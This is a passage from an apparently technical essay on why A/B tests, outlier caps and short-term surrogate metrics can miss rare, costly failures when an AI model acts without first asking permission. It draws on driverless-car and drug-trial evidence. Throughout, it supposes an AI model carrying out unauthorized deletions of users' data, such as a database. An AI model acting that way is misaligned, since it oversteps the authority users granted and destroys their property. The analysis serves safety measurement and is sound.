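| Severe failures per million sessions under ask-first | Sessions per arm to detect a 50% rise | To detect a doubling | To detect a tenfold rise |
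|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78,000 | 24,000 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 780,000 | 235,000 | 11,000 |
| 10 | 7.8 million | 2.35 million | 106,000 |
| 1 | 78 million | 23.5 million | 1.1 million |
| 0.1 | 780 million | 235 million | 11 million |

The last row is for the rate of $1.9 million losses under ask-first. The tenfold column is rough because a normal distribution fits poorly when one arm is expected to have a single failure.

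Companies often fix the sample size and then calculate the smallest effect they could detect. Microsoft's *Beyond Power Analysis* recommends checking that a feature could plausibly have an effect that large. For time spent in Microsoft Teams, one week of full traffic was enough to detect a change of 0.3%. The act-first test could reliably detect a rise in severe failures only if the rate went from 10 per million to about 64 per million. At $20,000 per failure, a rise that large would cost more than ten times what the feature saves. Act-first stops being worthwhile at 15 per million, and detecting a rise that small takes 7.8 million sessions per arm.

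Microsoft also advises teams to prefer metrics that have moved significantly in many past tests, which gives a team another reason to drop a count of severe failures.

Some companies do have enough traffic. The Bing experiments described earlier averaged about 19 million users each, and a test of that size, split evenly, could detect a doubling of a severe-failure rate of about 2.5 per million. If the act-first company needed two weeks to collect its 400,000 sessions, it would need about 24 weeks to collect 4.7 million. The longer test would also cause about 47 severe failures in its act-first arm, 24 more than ask-first would have caused in the same sessions, at an extra cost of about $470,000.

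### Two failures against four

Counts of rare independent events follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so small counts vary a lot relative to their size. With two failures expected under ask-first and four under act-first, act-first will have fewer failures in 15% of tests and the same number in 12%. The more dangerous version will therefore look at least as safe in about 27% of tests.

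The formula above puts the test's power to detect the doubling at about 13%, but it relies on a bell curve approximation. An exact test, which uses the small counts directly, would find a significant increase only about 5% of the time. The result would be significant (p = 0.03) if all six failures occurred in the act-first arm, but not if five occurred there and one in the other arm.

### Why the number of failures matters more than the number of sessions

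Every entry in the doubling column corresponds to about 24 failures in one arm and 47 in the other. Both versions complete nearly every session without a severe failure, so one more uneventful session provides almost no evidence about which is safer. The standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so a rate estimated from 100 failures has a standard error of about 10% of its value, whether the failures came from a million sessions or a billion.

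Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, show the same thing for tests of whether a measurement is related to a rare event. When they held the number of events at 100 and increased the total sample from 200 to 2,000, power leveled off well below 100%. When events made up half the sample throughout, power quickly approached 100%. They also got nearly full power using all the events and a small subset of the non-events. A company investigating what leads to severe failures could therefore study every failure closely and only a sample of ordinary sessions.

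Repeated sessions by one user add less information than sessions by different users, because the user's permissions, backups and habits carry over. The usual correction divides the number of sessions by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of sessions per user and ρ is the correlation between sessions by the same user. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety tests whose prompts come from shared templates. With 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, which would make 200,000 sessions worth about 59,000.

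For severe failures, a ρ of 0.1 is probably too high. When events are this rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a user who has had one failure will have another in any given other session, and that chance is reduced because people who lose a database tend to change their settings. With ρ = 0.01 and 25 sessions per user, the design effect is 1.24, and the test still has an effective sample size of about 161,000 sessions. The batches of failures described earlier, in which one fault hits many users at once, distort the calculation more.

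The measured rate of harm also depends on whether the tester counts prompts or responses. Kaur points to Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users would face.

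### When no failures occur

The chance of no failures in n independent sessions is about e^(−np), where p is the failure rate per session. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n sessions without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for p is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

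If 200,000 sessions produce no severe failures, the limit is 15 per million. For act-first, that would rule out the true rate of 20 per million, but the chance of such a result is only 1.8%. If the company first tried act-first on 20,000 sessions, it would have a 67% chance of seeing no failures, which would give a limit of 150 per million.

The rule describes one version at a time and is poorly suited to comparing two. If neither arm has a failure, both get the same upper limit, however much their true failure rates differ. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule to compare interventions can produce incoherent assessments, because its pessimistic estimates compound when probabilities are combined.

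Kaur measures how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. For 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set called AdvBench, and harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, the ratio for a clean result is

(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77

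Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%. Halving the odds of the higher rate would take 1,386 prompts without a failure, or about 139,000 if the rates were 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000.

When harm is more common, a clean result is strong evidence. If the possible failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on the same 520 prompts is about 0.07 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower. For act-first, with possible rates of 20 and 10 failures per million, 200,000 clean sessions would give a ratio of 0.14, enough to reduce a 50% suspicion that the higher rate is correct to 12%. For the giant losses, with possible rates of 0.2 and 0.1 per million, the ratio is 0.98, so a company that sees none in those sessions has learned almost nothing about which rate is correct.

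An A/B test on live traffic has the advantage over a benchmark of sampling real use directly, at least for the users and weeks it covers. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks differed markedly from ordinary user queries, and a benchmark result with no failures sets no limit on harm in real use without some assumption linking the benchmark to that use.

### Using evidence from before the test

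A company could be cautious and use the upper limit as its estimate of the failure rate. After 200,000 sessions without a failure, it would assume 15 failures per million sessions, an expected cost of $0.30 a session, even if the feature were harmless. After only 20,000 such sessions, the expected cost would be $3 a session, enough to block almost any new feature. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such caution can be counterproductive when the estimates feed into decisions, and that using all the available information is better.

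One way to combine earlier evidence with a test result is to express that evidence as a number of failures and sessions. Suppose the company's experience with similar assistants is equivalent to 10 failures in a million sessions. If an assistant that acts without asking permission then runs for 200,000 sessions without a failure, the combined estimate is 10 failures in 1.2 million sessions, or 8.3 per million. The clean test lowers the estimate only a little from 10 per million. The danger is that the earlier evidence comes from assistants that asked permission and so is a poor guide to one that does not.

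### Driverless cars

Developers of driverless cars faced the same problem a decade ago. In 2013, US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. This calculation applies the rule of three to miles instead of sessions. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Showing that driverless cars were 20% safer, with 80% power, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

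Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. They noted that fewer miles might be enough for a non-inferiority test, which would check only that the cars were not much worse than human drivers.

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. These figures imply about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

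This took far less than 11 billion miles because the improvement was much bigger than 20% and serious-injury crashes are more common than deaths. At the human rate of 0.21 per million miles in those areas, about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash would have been enough to show an improvement. Deaths alone are still hard to judge. The total is just short of 275 million miles, Kalra and Paddock's lowest requirement, so even a record with no deaths would not quite have been enough. At Waymo's recent pace of 4 million miles a week, 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

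Parts of a large sample can still be too small to measure rare harm. In an earlier count, a typical driver covering Waymo's miles in Atlanta would have been expected to have about 1.2 serious crashes, and Waymo had none. An average driver would have had a 30% chance of also having none.

These comparisons are not randomized, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Still, they are good evidence that removing the human driver can greatly reduce harm. Most of that evidence came from carrying passengers, after Waymo had decided on other grounds that the cars were safe enough to release. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an engineering mailing-list discussion, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignored such grounds. The contributor argues that nobody would build a car without reasons to think it safe, and that miles driven safely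 add to that confidence. But the contributor agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove, and says that confidence after safe driving still depends heavily on confidence before it.

### Counting commoner events

Companies can also count a more common event that tends to precede severe failures. Suppose both versions of an assistant start an unauthorized deletion 1,000 times per million sessions. Ask-first flags half of these as consequential and asks users, who refuse, so it completes 500, while act-first completes all 1,000. If 2% of completed deletions destroy something valuable and irreplaceable, the severe-failure rates are 10 and 20 per million, as before. In a test with 200,000 sessions per arm, ask-first would complete about 100 deletions and act-first about 200, a difference almost six standard errors from zero.

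The choice of event matters. If the company had counted deletions that the assistant started, it would have found 200 in each arm and concluded that nothing had changed. The general relationship is

severe failures = precursors × chance that a precursor becomes severe + severe failures without a precursor

A change in the precursor count accurately reflects the change in severe failures only if a precursor is equally likely to become severe in both arms, and if severe failures without a precursor are rare or equally common in both. An approval step can easily violate the first condition. If ask-first users refuse the most dangerous deletions and approve the harmless ones, the remaining deletions are less dangerous than those under act-first, and the count understates the harm act-first adds. If act-first's extra deletions are mostly temporary files, the count overstates that harm.

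Waymo's figures show that the chance of an injury crash being serious can change. About three of its cars' roughly 183 injury crashes were serious, or 1.6%, compared with about 5.7% for the human benchmark. Comparing injury crashes alone would therefore show an improvement but understate the reduction in serious crashes. A company that used coding errors as the precursor to severe failures could instead overstate the improvement, because an agent can get better at writing code without getting much better at staying within its authority.

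### Harm labeled by a model

Finding precursors among millions of sessions takes a lot of reading, and language models can now do much of it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks the platform's rules. Each day the system samples items, picking popular and risky-looking ones more often, and a language model labels them. The estimate gives less weight to items that were more likely to be picked, which removes the sampling bias. Favoring risky items raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

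With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the smallest change the system can detect with 80% power is 5.0% to 6.5% of the usual level. Dobi and colleagues use such thresholds for weekly alerts rather than for comparing two arms of an experiment. This sensitivity depends on having plenty of violations to find among billions of views. Better sampling reduces the number of labels needed when labels are scarce, but it cannot help a test in which only six severe failures have happened.

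Labeling errors are a bigger problem for rare events. If 0.1% of content breaks the rules and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are wrong. With severe failures at 10 per million, the same error rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every 10 real failures. The measured rates for the two assistants would be about 1,010 and 1,020 per million, and detecting that difference would take about 160 million sessions per arm instead of 2.35 million. A company can avoid this by having people check every flagged session, since an arm of 200,000 would have only about 200.

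Pinterest also uses labeled content to measure outcomes in A/B tests. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that groups content by an existing model's risk score and uses labeled samples to estimate how often content in each group belongs to a category. The method then estimates the category's share of views in each arm from the number of views each group received. In one test, direct labeling put that share at 3.83% in the control arm and 3.67% in the treatment arm (p = 0.31). The score-based method, repeated daily, found a consistent drop of about 4% (p < 0.001).

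The method assumes that a given score means the same thing in both arms. Xu and colleagues note that this can fail between types of content. At the same score, for instance, AI-generated images may be more common in art than in home decor. In another test, which filtered out content with high scores, the method estimated drops of 27% and 36% in two categories, compared with 19% and 24% from direct labels. Chance could explain the gaps, but the assumption could plausibly fail when a change acts on the score itself. It could also fail when an approval step is removed, because a risk score calibrated on sessions where people could refuse may mean something different once they can't.

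The company needs a record of severe failures to check whether a precursor tracks them. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96 events. The company could collect them over years and across versions, but this only helps if precursors have stayed about equally dangerous throughout. Extreme-value statistics, which extrapolates from large losses to larger ones, depends on a similar assumption about losses nobody has yet seen. The company should also count how often the precursor occurred without a severe failure following, since almost any accident seems to have had warning signs when people look for them afterward.

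## Outlier capping and variance reduction

Counting severe failures ignores how much each one costs, so a company may prefer to measure losses in dollars. But analysts usually limit the influence of extreme values before averaging, which can remove most of the cost of severe failures from the result.

Experimenters have a good reason to cap outliers. In *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data*, Wang and Burke (2019) looked at two weeks of customer spending at eBay. Among customers who bought something, 89% spent less than $200. The top 1% spent from $1,250 to a couple of hundred thousand dollars each and accounted for 28% of total spending. Even with two million customers in each arm, a test could reliably detect only a change of 7.5% or more in average spending, and most of eBay's experiments have smaller effects.

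### Winsorizing, trimming and Huber estimation

Winsorizing, or capping, replaces any value beyond a threshold with the threshold. For a cap c on high values,

capped value = min(Y, c)

The threshold can be a fixed amount or a percentile of the data. Trimming drops the extreme values altogether. If an analyst sorts n values from lowest to highest and cuts g from each end,

trimmed mean = (Y₍g+1₎ + … + Y₍n−g₎) / (n − 2g)

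Huber estimation keeps every value but limits its pull. The ordinary average is the number that minimizes the sum of squared distances to the data, so a value ten times as far away pulls ten times as hard. Huber estimation instead minimizes the sum of

L(ε) = ½ε² if |ε| ≤ δ, and δ(|ε| − ½δ) if |ε| > δ

where ε is the distance between a value and the estimate. Past δ, a value pulls no harder however far away it is. Wang and Burke set δ at 1.345 standard deviations. In their simulations, capping and Huber estimation each cut the mean squared error of the estimated effect by a factor of roughly a thousand.

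The price is that all three methods change the quantity being estimated. For capping, Zaidi, Reimherr and colleagues (2026), in *On the Benefit of Blocking for Online Experiments with Skewed Data*, give the exact difference:

true effect − capped effect = E[(Y₁ − c)₊] − E[(Y₀ − c)₊]

Y₁ and Y₀ are a user's outcomes under the changed and current versions, E is the average over users, and (Y − c)₊ is the amount by which an outcome exceeds the cap, or zero if it doesn't. A larger sample reduces the noise but not this difference. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the example of capping the wealth of the richest households, which changes the population the data describe.

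Zaidi and colleagues at Meta simulated tests on a population where the top 1% held 40% of the total. When a change helped only the top 10%, capping removed 56% of the effect, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 68% of the time. In another simulation, most of the population gained a little and the largest members lost enough to bring the average effect to zero, but capping made the change look beneficial on average. Act-first has a more extreme version of this pattern of small gains for most and large losses for a few.

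### A $500 cap on losses

If the company records no loss as more than $500, the ten extra failures per million sessions cost act-first very little:

measured effect = $0.10 − 0.00001 × $500 = +$0.095

The true effect is −$0.10. The cap has removed $19,500 from each failure, or $0.195 a session.

Without the cap, the standard error would be about $0.25 a session, and an estimate equal to the true effect would be inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from −$0.58 to +$0.38. With the cap, the standard error is about $0.017, and the estimate is more than five standard errors above zero even though the true effect is negative.

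The other methods bring the measured effect even closer to the value of the time saved. These figures assume that time saved follows a bell curve:

| Method | How it treats a $20,000 loss | Average measured effect per session |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Counts $20,000 | −$0.10 |
| $500 cap | Counts $500 | +$0.095 |
| Huber estimation, δ = 1.345 standard deviations | Limits its pull to that of a loss of about $100 | +$0.099 |
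| Cap at the 99.9th percentile of losses | Counts about $15 | +$0.10 |
| Trimming 1% from each end | Drops the session | +$0.10 |

The percentile cap has such a large effect because severe failures are so rare. In every million sessions, 1,000 lie beyond the 99.9th percentile. Act-first has only 20 severe failures per million sessions, so all of them lie beyond that percentile, and the cap gives each one the value of a routine bad session.

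A higher fixed cap helps only if the company knows how large losses can get. If every failure costs $20,000, any cap above $10,000 gives the estimated effect the right sign. But if one failure in 100 costs $1,901,000 and the rest cost $1,000, the cap has to be above $901,000. A company that chose $50,000 as a generous cap would reject act-first in the first case and ship it in the second.

### Default caps on testing platforms

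Statsig's *Winsorization* gives the 99.9th percentile as the default cap on the company's cloud service for A/B tests. OpenAI bought Statsig in 2025, and teams across ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex rely on the platform, though they may not use the default cap. On Optimizely, a competing platform, teams have to turn capping on, and the default is then the 99th percentile, according to the company's *Outlier management*.

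The effect of capping on severe failures depends on details that a manager reading the results may never see. For example, by default Statsig caps only high values, so it would shrink a severe failure in a cost metric but not in a net-value metric, where the failure is a large negative number.

The effect of a cap also depends on which sessions are used to calculate the percentile. Suppose a metric records the cost of severe failures and is zero in every other session. Statsig calculates percentiles from non-zero values, so the threshold would come only from the few failures and the cap would remove little. If the calculation included every session, the 99.9th percentile would be $0 and the cap would erase every loss. Eppo's *Subjects included in winsorization thresholds* describes a setting that controls this choice. In its example, the 95th percentile of the same revenue data is 400, 435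 or 475, depending on which users are included.

### Thresholds set separately in each arm

Capping can also produce false positives. Wang and Burke ran 500 simulated A/A tests with 500,000 customers and capped each arm at its own 99th percentile. At a significance threshold of 0.1, about 50 tests should have been significant by chance, but 79 were. The 99th percentile varies a lot when the tail is heavy. In one case it was $1,069 in one arm and $947 in the other, which widened the difference between the capped averages. When both arms had the same cap, 46 tests were significant. Huber estimation had the same problem: 93 tests were significant when Wang and Burke fitted each arm separately, and 45 when they fitted both together. They found the distortion from separate caps less serious in tests with more than two million customers.

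Each arm can have its own threshold without inflating the false positive rate if the standard error accounts for this. Charette and Boudreault (2025), in *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests*, trimmed each arm separately and used a test designed for trimmed means. Their false positive rates stayed between 4.7% and 5.0%, against a target of 5%.

A shared threshold can also cause problems when the groups are not randomized and start at different levels. In *Separate versus Pooled Winsorization in Difference-in-Differences*, Chao, Hu and Huang (2026) reanalyzed complaints against investment advisers before and after a change of regulator. The p-value was 0.18 without capping, 0.03 with a shared threshold and 0.06 with separate ones. An analyst who saw those results first could pick the rule that gave the conclusion they wanted, so a team should fix its rule before the test begins.

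### CUPED

CUPED, short for Controlled Experiments Using Pre-Experiment Data, reduces noise without changing the quantity being estimated. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, and major testing platforms have since adopted it. If one arm happens to contain users who were already heavy spenders, CUPED subtracts the part of its average that their past spending predicts:

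adjusted average = Ȳ − θ(X̄ − X̄ of both arms together)

Ȳ is the arm's average outcome during the test, and X̄ is its average on some measure from before the test. The θ that minimizes the variance is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Random assignment gives both arms the same expected X̄, so the correction doesn't change the expected treatment effect. The variance falls to 1 − r² times its original value, where r is the correlation between X and Y. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the variance, as doubling the number of users would.

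CUPED would therefore leave act-first's expected effect at −$0.10. But it would hardly reduce the noise from severe failures, because past behavior predicts them poorly. If the correlation between failures in two sessions by the same user is 0.01, adjusting for one earlier session reduces the variance by 0.01%, about as much as adding 20 sessions to an arm of 200,000.

Identifying the users at risk would also do little to reduce variance. Suppose the company could identify a tenth of users who would suffer all of act-first's severe failures. Their failure rate would be 200 per million sessions, but adjusting for membership in this group would reduce the variance of the failure count by only about 0.02%, because nearly all of their sessions would still end without a failure. The information would be far more useful for deciding where to test. Testing only these users would reduce the sessions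 needed to detect a doubling of the failure rate from 2.35 million per arm to about 235,000, but it would concentrate the risk on the people most likely to be hurt.

Charette and Boudreault, of Shopify, combined CUPED with trimming. They simulated tests with 100,000 users per arm. In these tests, 90% of users spent nothing, a few spent very large amounts, and the treatment raised average spending from 5 to 5.25.

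| Analysis | Power with well-correlated past data |
|---|---|
| Plain averages | 4% |
| CUPED | 5% |
| 1% trimmed from each end | 29% |
| Trimming and CUPED | 66% |

When the past data were almost uncorrelated with the outcome, CUPED added no noticeable benefit. Trimming shrank the true effect from 0.25 to 0.024, so the combined method was much better at detecting that something had changed, but it estimated about a tenth of the change in the average. Charette and Boudreault warn that trimming can lead to poor decisions when a treatment affects the tail differently from the rest, though they consider it reasonable when the alternative is to learn nothing.

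### Accurate estimates and good decisions

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *STATE*, compared bias and variance on data from Meituan, a Chinese food delivery platform. They ran 1,000 A/A tests on 200,000 users each. For spending per user, they measured how much each method reduced the variance, and how often its 95% intervals contained the true effect of zero (in parentheses):

| Method | No cap | Cap at 99.9th percentile | Cap at 99th percentile |
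|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 0% (94.8%) | 12% (94.7%) | 22% (94.5%) |
| CUPED | 33% (93.9%) | 38% (93.9%) | 50% (93.5%) |
| CUPED with machine-learning predictions | 44% (94.5%) | 57% (94.3%) | 71% (94.0%) |

Lower caps reduced variance but slightly worsened coverage, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as growing bias. Their own method, which keeps extreme values but gives them less weight, reduced variance by 81% with 95.2% coverage.

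The differences in coverage are small enough that chance could explain much of them. More importantly, an A/A test has no real effect in the tail for a cap to remove. Zhou and colleagues assume that the treatment does not affect extreme values, such as an order from someone buying dinner for a group of friends. This assumption is plausible for a change to a food app, but not for an assistant that has just gained the ability to delete data without asking.

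Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Estimators for Randomized Control Trials*, compared 28 estimation methods on 556 Amazon supply-chain experiments. The most accurate estimates came from a method that capped 0.5% of values and adjusted for past data. But the plain, uncapped difference in averages led to the best launch decisions, losing the least money through shipping bad changes and rejecting good ones. This is good evidence against capping by default in tests used to decide what to ship. It is weaker evidence about act-first, because even an uncapped average misses large losses that don't happen during the test.

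### When a cap is harmless

Without a cap, one bad record can dominate a test's result. If a logging error credits a single act-first session with saving $1 million, the arm's average rises by $5 a session, 50 times the real benefit. Genuine values can also mislead. Optimizely describes a shop with an average order of $200 and a few orders 100 or even 1,000 times as large, and most of those large orders could easily land in one arm.

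Defenders of capping also point out that a company can track harm as a separate metric. Optimizely does not cap yes-or-no metrics, so capping time saved at the 99th percentile would not change a count of severe failures.

Reporting a count of failures alongside the capped average is enough when the failures are common enough to compare and similar enough in cost for a count to represent them. Broken code usually meets both conditions. Severe failures under act-first do not meet the first, because the test would record too few of them. If a few failures cost $1.9 million, they do not meet the second either. The company also has to give the count some weight in the launch decision. Otherwise it will report the failures but decide based on the capped average.

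### Keeping large losses in the results

A company can report the capped average alongside the uncapped count of failures and the amount the cap removed from each arm. For act-first, a $500 cap would typically remove $78,000 from the treatment arm and $39,000 from the control arm. The $39,000 difference is about twice the total benefit shown by the capped average, which would give a manager reason to ask what happened in the capped sessions.

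The social media company ShareChat does something similar for spending on its live streams. *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (Pokharna, Jeunen et al., 2026) describes a metric that is less sensitive to the biggest spenders. ShareChat shows it next to the raw metric so that teams notice when the two move in different directions. The company accepts the adjusted metric alone for low-risk changes but requires longer confirmation for high-risk launches.

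ShareChat also caps spending at the 99.999th percentile to guard against data errors. The cap usually affects fewer than five users per experiment, but it can still hide a giant loss. In the act-first test, it would apply to the four largest losses among 400,000 sessions. If all six expected failures cost $20,000 each, the cap would change nothing, because the threshold would also be $20,000. If one cost $1,901,000 and the others $1,000 each, the cap would reduce the giant loss to $1,000.

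Someone should therefore review every value that a cap changes. In the act-first test, a $500 cap on losses would change about six sessions, few enough for an engineer to read each log in full. The engineer would correct or discard erroneous records and restore real losses at full cost. Some costs would need revising, because a loss can turn out smaller than it first appears. The PocketOS deletion, for example, looked permanent until Railway recovered the data. A cap at the 99.9th percentile would leave about 400 sessions to review, nearly all of them routine, so a fixed cap well above ordinary losses makes the review much easier.

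## Short-term measures that stand in for delayed harm

A company can give full weight to every loss in its test and still miss the losses that come after the test ends. On the third day of a two-week test, an assistant might delete a folder of old contracts that nobody looks for until a dispute the following year. Few companies will wait that long to decide on a launch, so they rely on surrogates, which are short-term measures that stand in for a long-term outcome.

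### The surrogate index

Medical researchers developed the theory of surrogates because many trials end before enough patients have died to compare survival. A cancer trial may use tumor size in place of mortality, for example. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the standard criterion for a surrogate in 1989. Let W be the treatment a person receives, S the surrogate, X whatever researchers recorded about the person beforehand, and Y the long-term outcome. The criterion is

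W and Y are independent, given S and X

If tumor size met this criterion, two similar patients with the same tumor size would have the same survival prospects whichever drug they had taken.

A single measure rarely captures everything a treatment does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into one prediction. They start with past data that contain the short-term measures and the long-term outcome but not the treatment. From these they estimate the surrogate index:

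μ(s, x) = average Y among past users with S = s and X = x

They then calculate the index for everyone in a new experiment, where the long-term outcome is still unknown, and compare the arms. With random assignment,

estimated long-run effect = (average index in treatment arm) − (average index in control arm)

If the index is a weighted sum of the measures, this becomes

estimated long-run effect = β₁ × (effect on measure 1) + β₂ × (effect on measure 2) + …

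where each β is the weight that a regression on the past data gives to that measure.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a California job training program with nine years of records. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and learned the index from three others. With six quarters of data, their estimate came close to the program's nine-year effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller.

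### What the index assumes

The index gives the right answer under three assumptions. First, assignment must be unconfounded, meaning that nothing unrecorded influences both who gets the change and how they fare. An A/B test ensures this by assigning users at random. Second, the measures must meet Prentice's criterion, which requires that the change affect the outcome only through them and that the measures and the outcome share no hidden cause. Third, the samples must be comparable, meaning that the measures predict the outcome in the new experiment just as they did in the past data.

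Athey and colleagues prove that the data behind an index cannot show that these assumptions are wrong, because the data never record the treatment and the long-term outcome for the same person. In one of their examples, a company uses clicks on an ad as a surrogate for purchases. Clicks predict purchases well when the ads are informative. If the company then tests a clickbait ad, clicks rise but interest in the product does not, so the index overestimates purchases. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's site, reduces the error.

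Act-first violates the second assumption. Suppose the company uses time saved in the first two weeks as its surrogate for net value over a year. Among past ask-first users, each extra dollar of time saved went with an extra dollar of net value, so β is 1 and the index predicts a gain of $0.10 a session. But a deleted database costs the user $20,000 however much time the assistant saved. The index leaves out this direct effect, which is worth −$0.20 a session. Hung and Chen (2026) point out in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* that such a direct effect cannot be identified when no data set contains both the treatment and the outcome.

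The company could add the number of severe failures as a second measure, with a weight of −$20,000 for each one. The prediction would then be correct on average, as long as every failure was discovered within two weeks. But there would still be only about six failures in the test, so the estimate would be as noisy as before.

An index based on time saved alone would look far more precise. Sigerson and colleagues note that surrogate indices often give much narrower confidence intervals than the long-run outcome does, particularly when the measures explain little of its variation. The intervals are narrower because the index replaces each user's actual outcome with a prediction, and predictions vary less. In the act-first test, the index would remove about as much noise as the $500 cap did, but it would also exclude all of the severe harm.

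### The surrogate paradox

In a surrogate paradox, a change improves the surrogate, and the surrogate goes with better outcomes, yet the change makes the outcome worse. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, describe how this could happen at a streaming service. People with plenty of free time watch more and are also less likely to cancel. A change could get them to watch more while putting off the people who were already close to cancelling. With invented numbers:

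| | Plenty of free time | Little free time | All subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of subscribers | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Hours watched per week before the change | 10 | 3 | 8.6 |
| Effect of the change on hours | +1 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Share who stay subscribed before the change | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Effect of the change on that share | 0 | −5 points | −1 point |

In the past data, people who watch seven more hours a week are 35 points more likely to stay, or 5 points per hour. The index therefore predicts that the change will raise retention by 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points, but the change actually lowers it by 1 point. The error arises even if the change affects retention only through hours watched, because most of the link between hours and retention comes from free time, which the service did not record.

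*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for spotting such cases. The same review recommends more confidence in a surrogate if the answer to all three is "probably not":

1. Could the treatment harm the outcome directly, without passing through the surrogate?
2. Could something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together?
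3. Could the treatment move the surrogate in one group of people, while the surrogate matters to the outcome in another?

The answers to the second and third questions are yes for the streaming service. For act-first, a yes to the first question alone makes time saved a poor surrogate.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the best-known surrogate paradox, drugs that improved a short-term measure killed patients. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs won approval because they suppressed these irregular beats, according to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested whether the drugs saved lives.

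The trial accepted patients who had at least six irregular beats an hour. Researchers randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after checking that the drug suppressed those beats, so by the surrogate measure, the treatment worked in everyone who received it. They stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991).

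| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Fainting, heart failure and nonlethal episodes of rapid heartbeat were about equally common in both groups, so counting these milder events would not have revealed the harm. A company that treats minor incidents as precursors of severe failures could be misled in the same way.

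The trial could detect the harm because death was a common outcome. Among only 1,498 patients, the death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, a difference of about four standard errors. Severe failures of autonomous actions are far too rare for a test that small to detect.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* warns that doctors have applied the trial's findings to heart conditions it didn't study. The trial also has limited relevance to software. It shows that a well-supported surrogate can improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse, but we can't estimate from one trial how often that happens.

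### How often short tests get the long run wrong

Sign reversals, in which a short-run benefit becomes a long-run harm or the opposite, seem to be rare on online platforms. Most participants in the workshop behind Sigerson and colleagues' paper did not consider them a widespread problem. They thought that published work overstates how common reversals are, because a reversal makes a more interesting paper. Microsoft has reported that it could not find any experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other.

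The most detailed evidence comes from *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which used the first 14 days of data from 200 Netflix tests with 1,098 treatment arms to predict the average outcome over 63 days. The two-week and two-month conclusions matched about 95% of the time. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched at two weeks, 79% were also significantly positive at two months, and none was significantly negative. The shorter tests would have found 65% of the changes that were winners at two months. By the paper's estimate, Netflix would have to run 53% more tests to make up for the missed winners, but shortening the tests would give it room for up to 300% more.

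The 95% figure is weak evidence because about 79% of the arms had no significant effect at two months, so always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right 79% of the time. The two outcomes also overlap, since the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average. The absence of harmful launches is better evidence that short tests work well for this kind of change.

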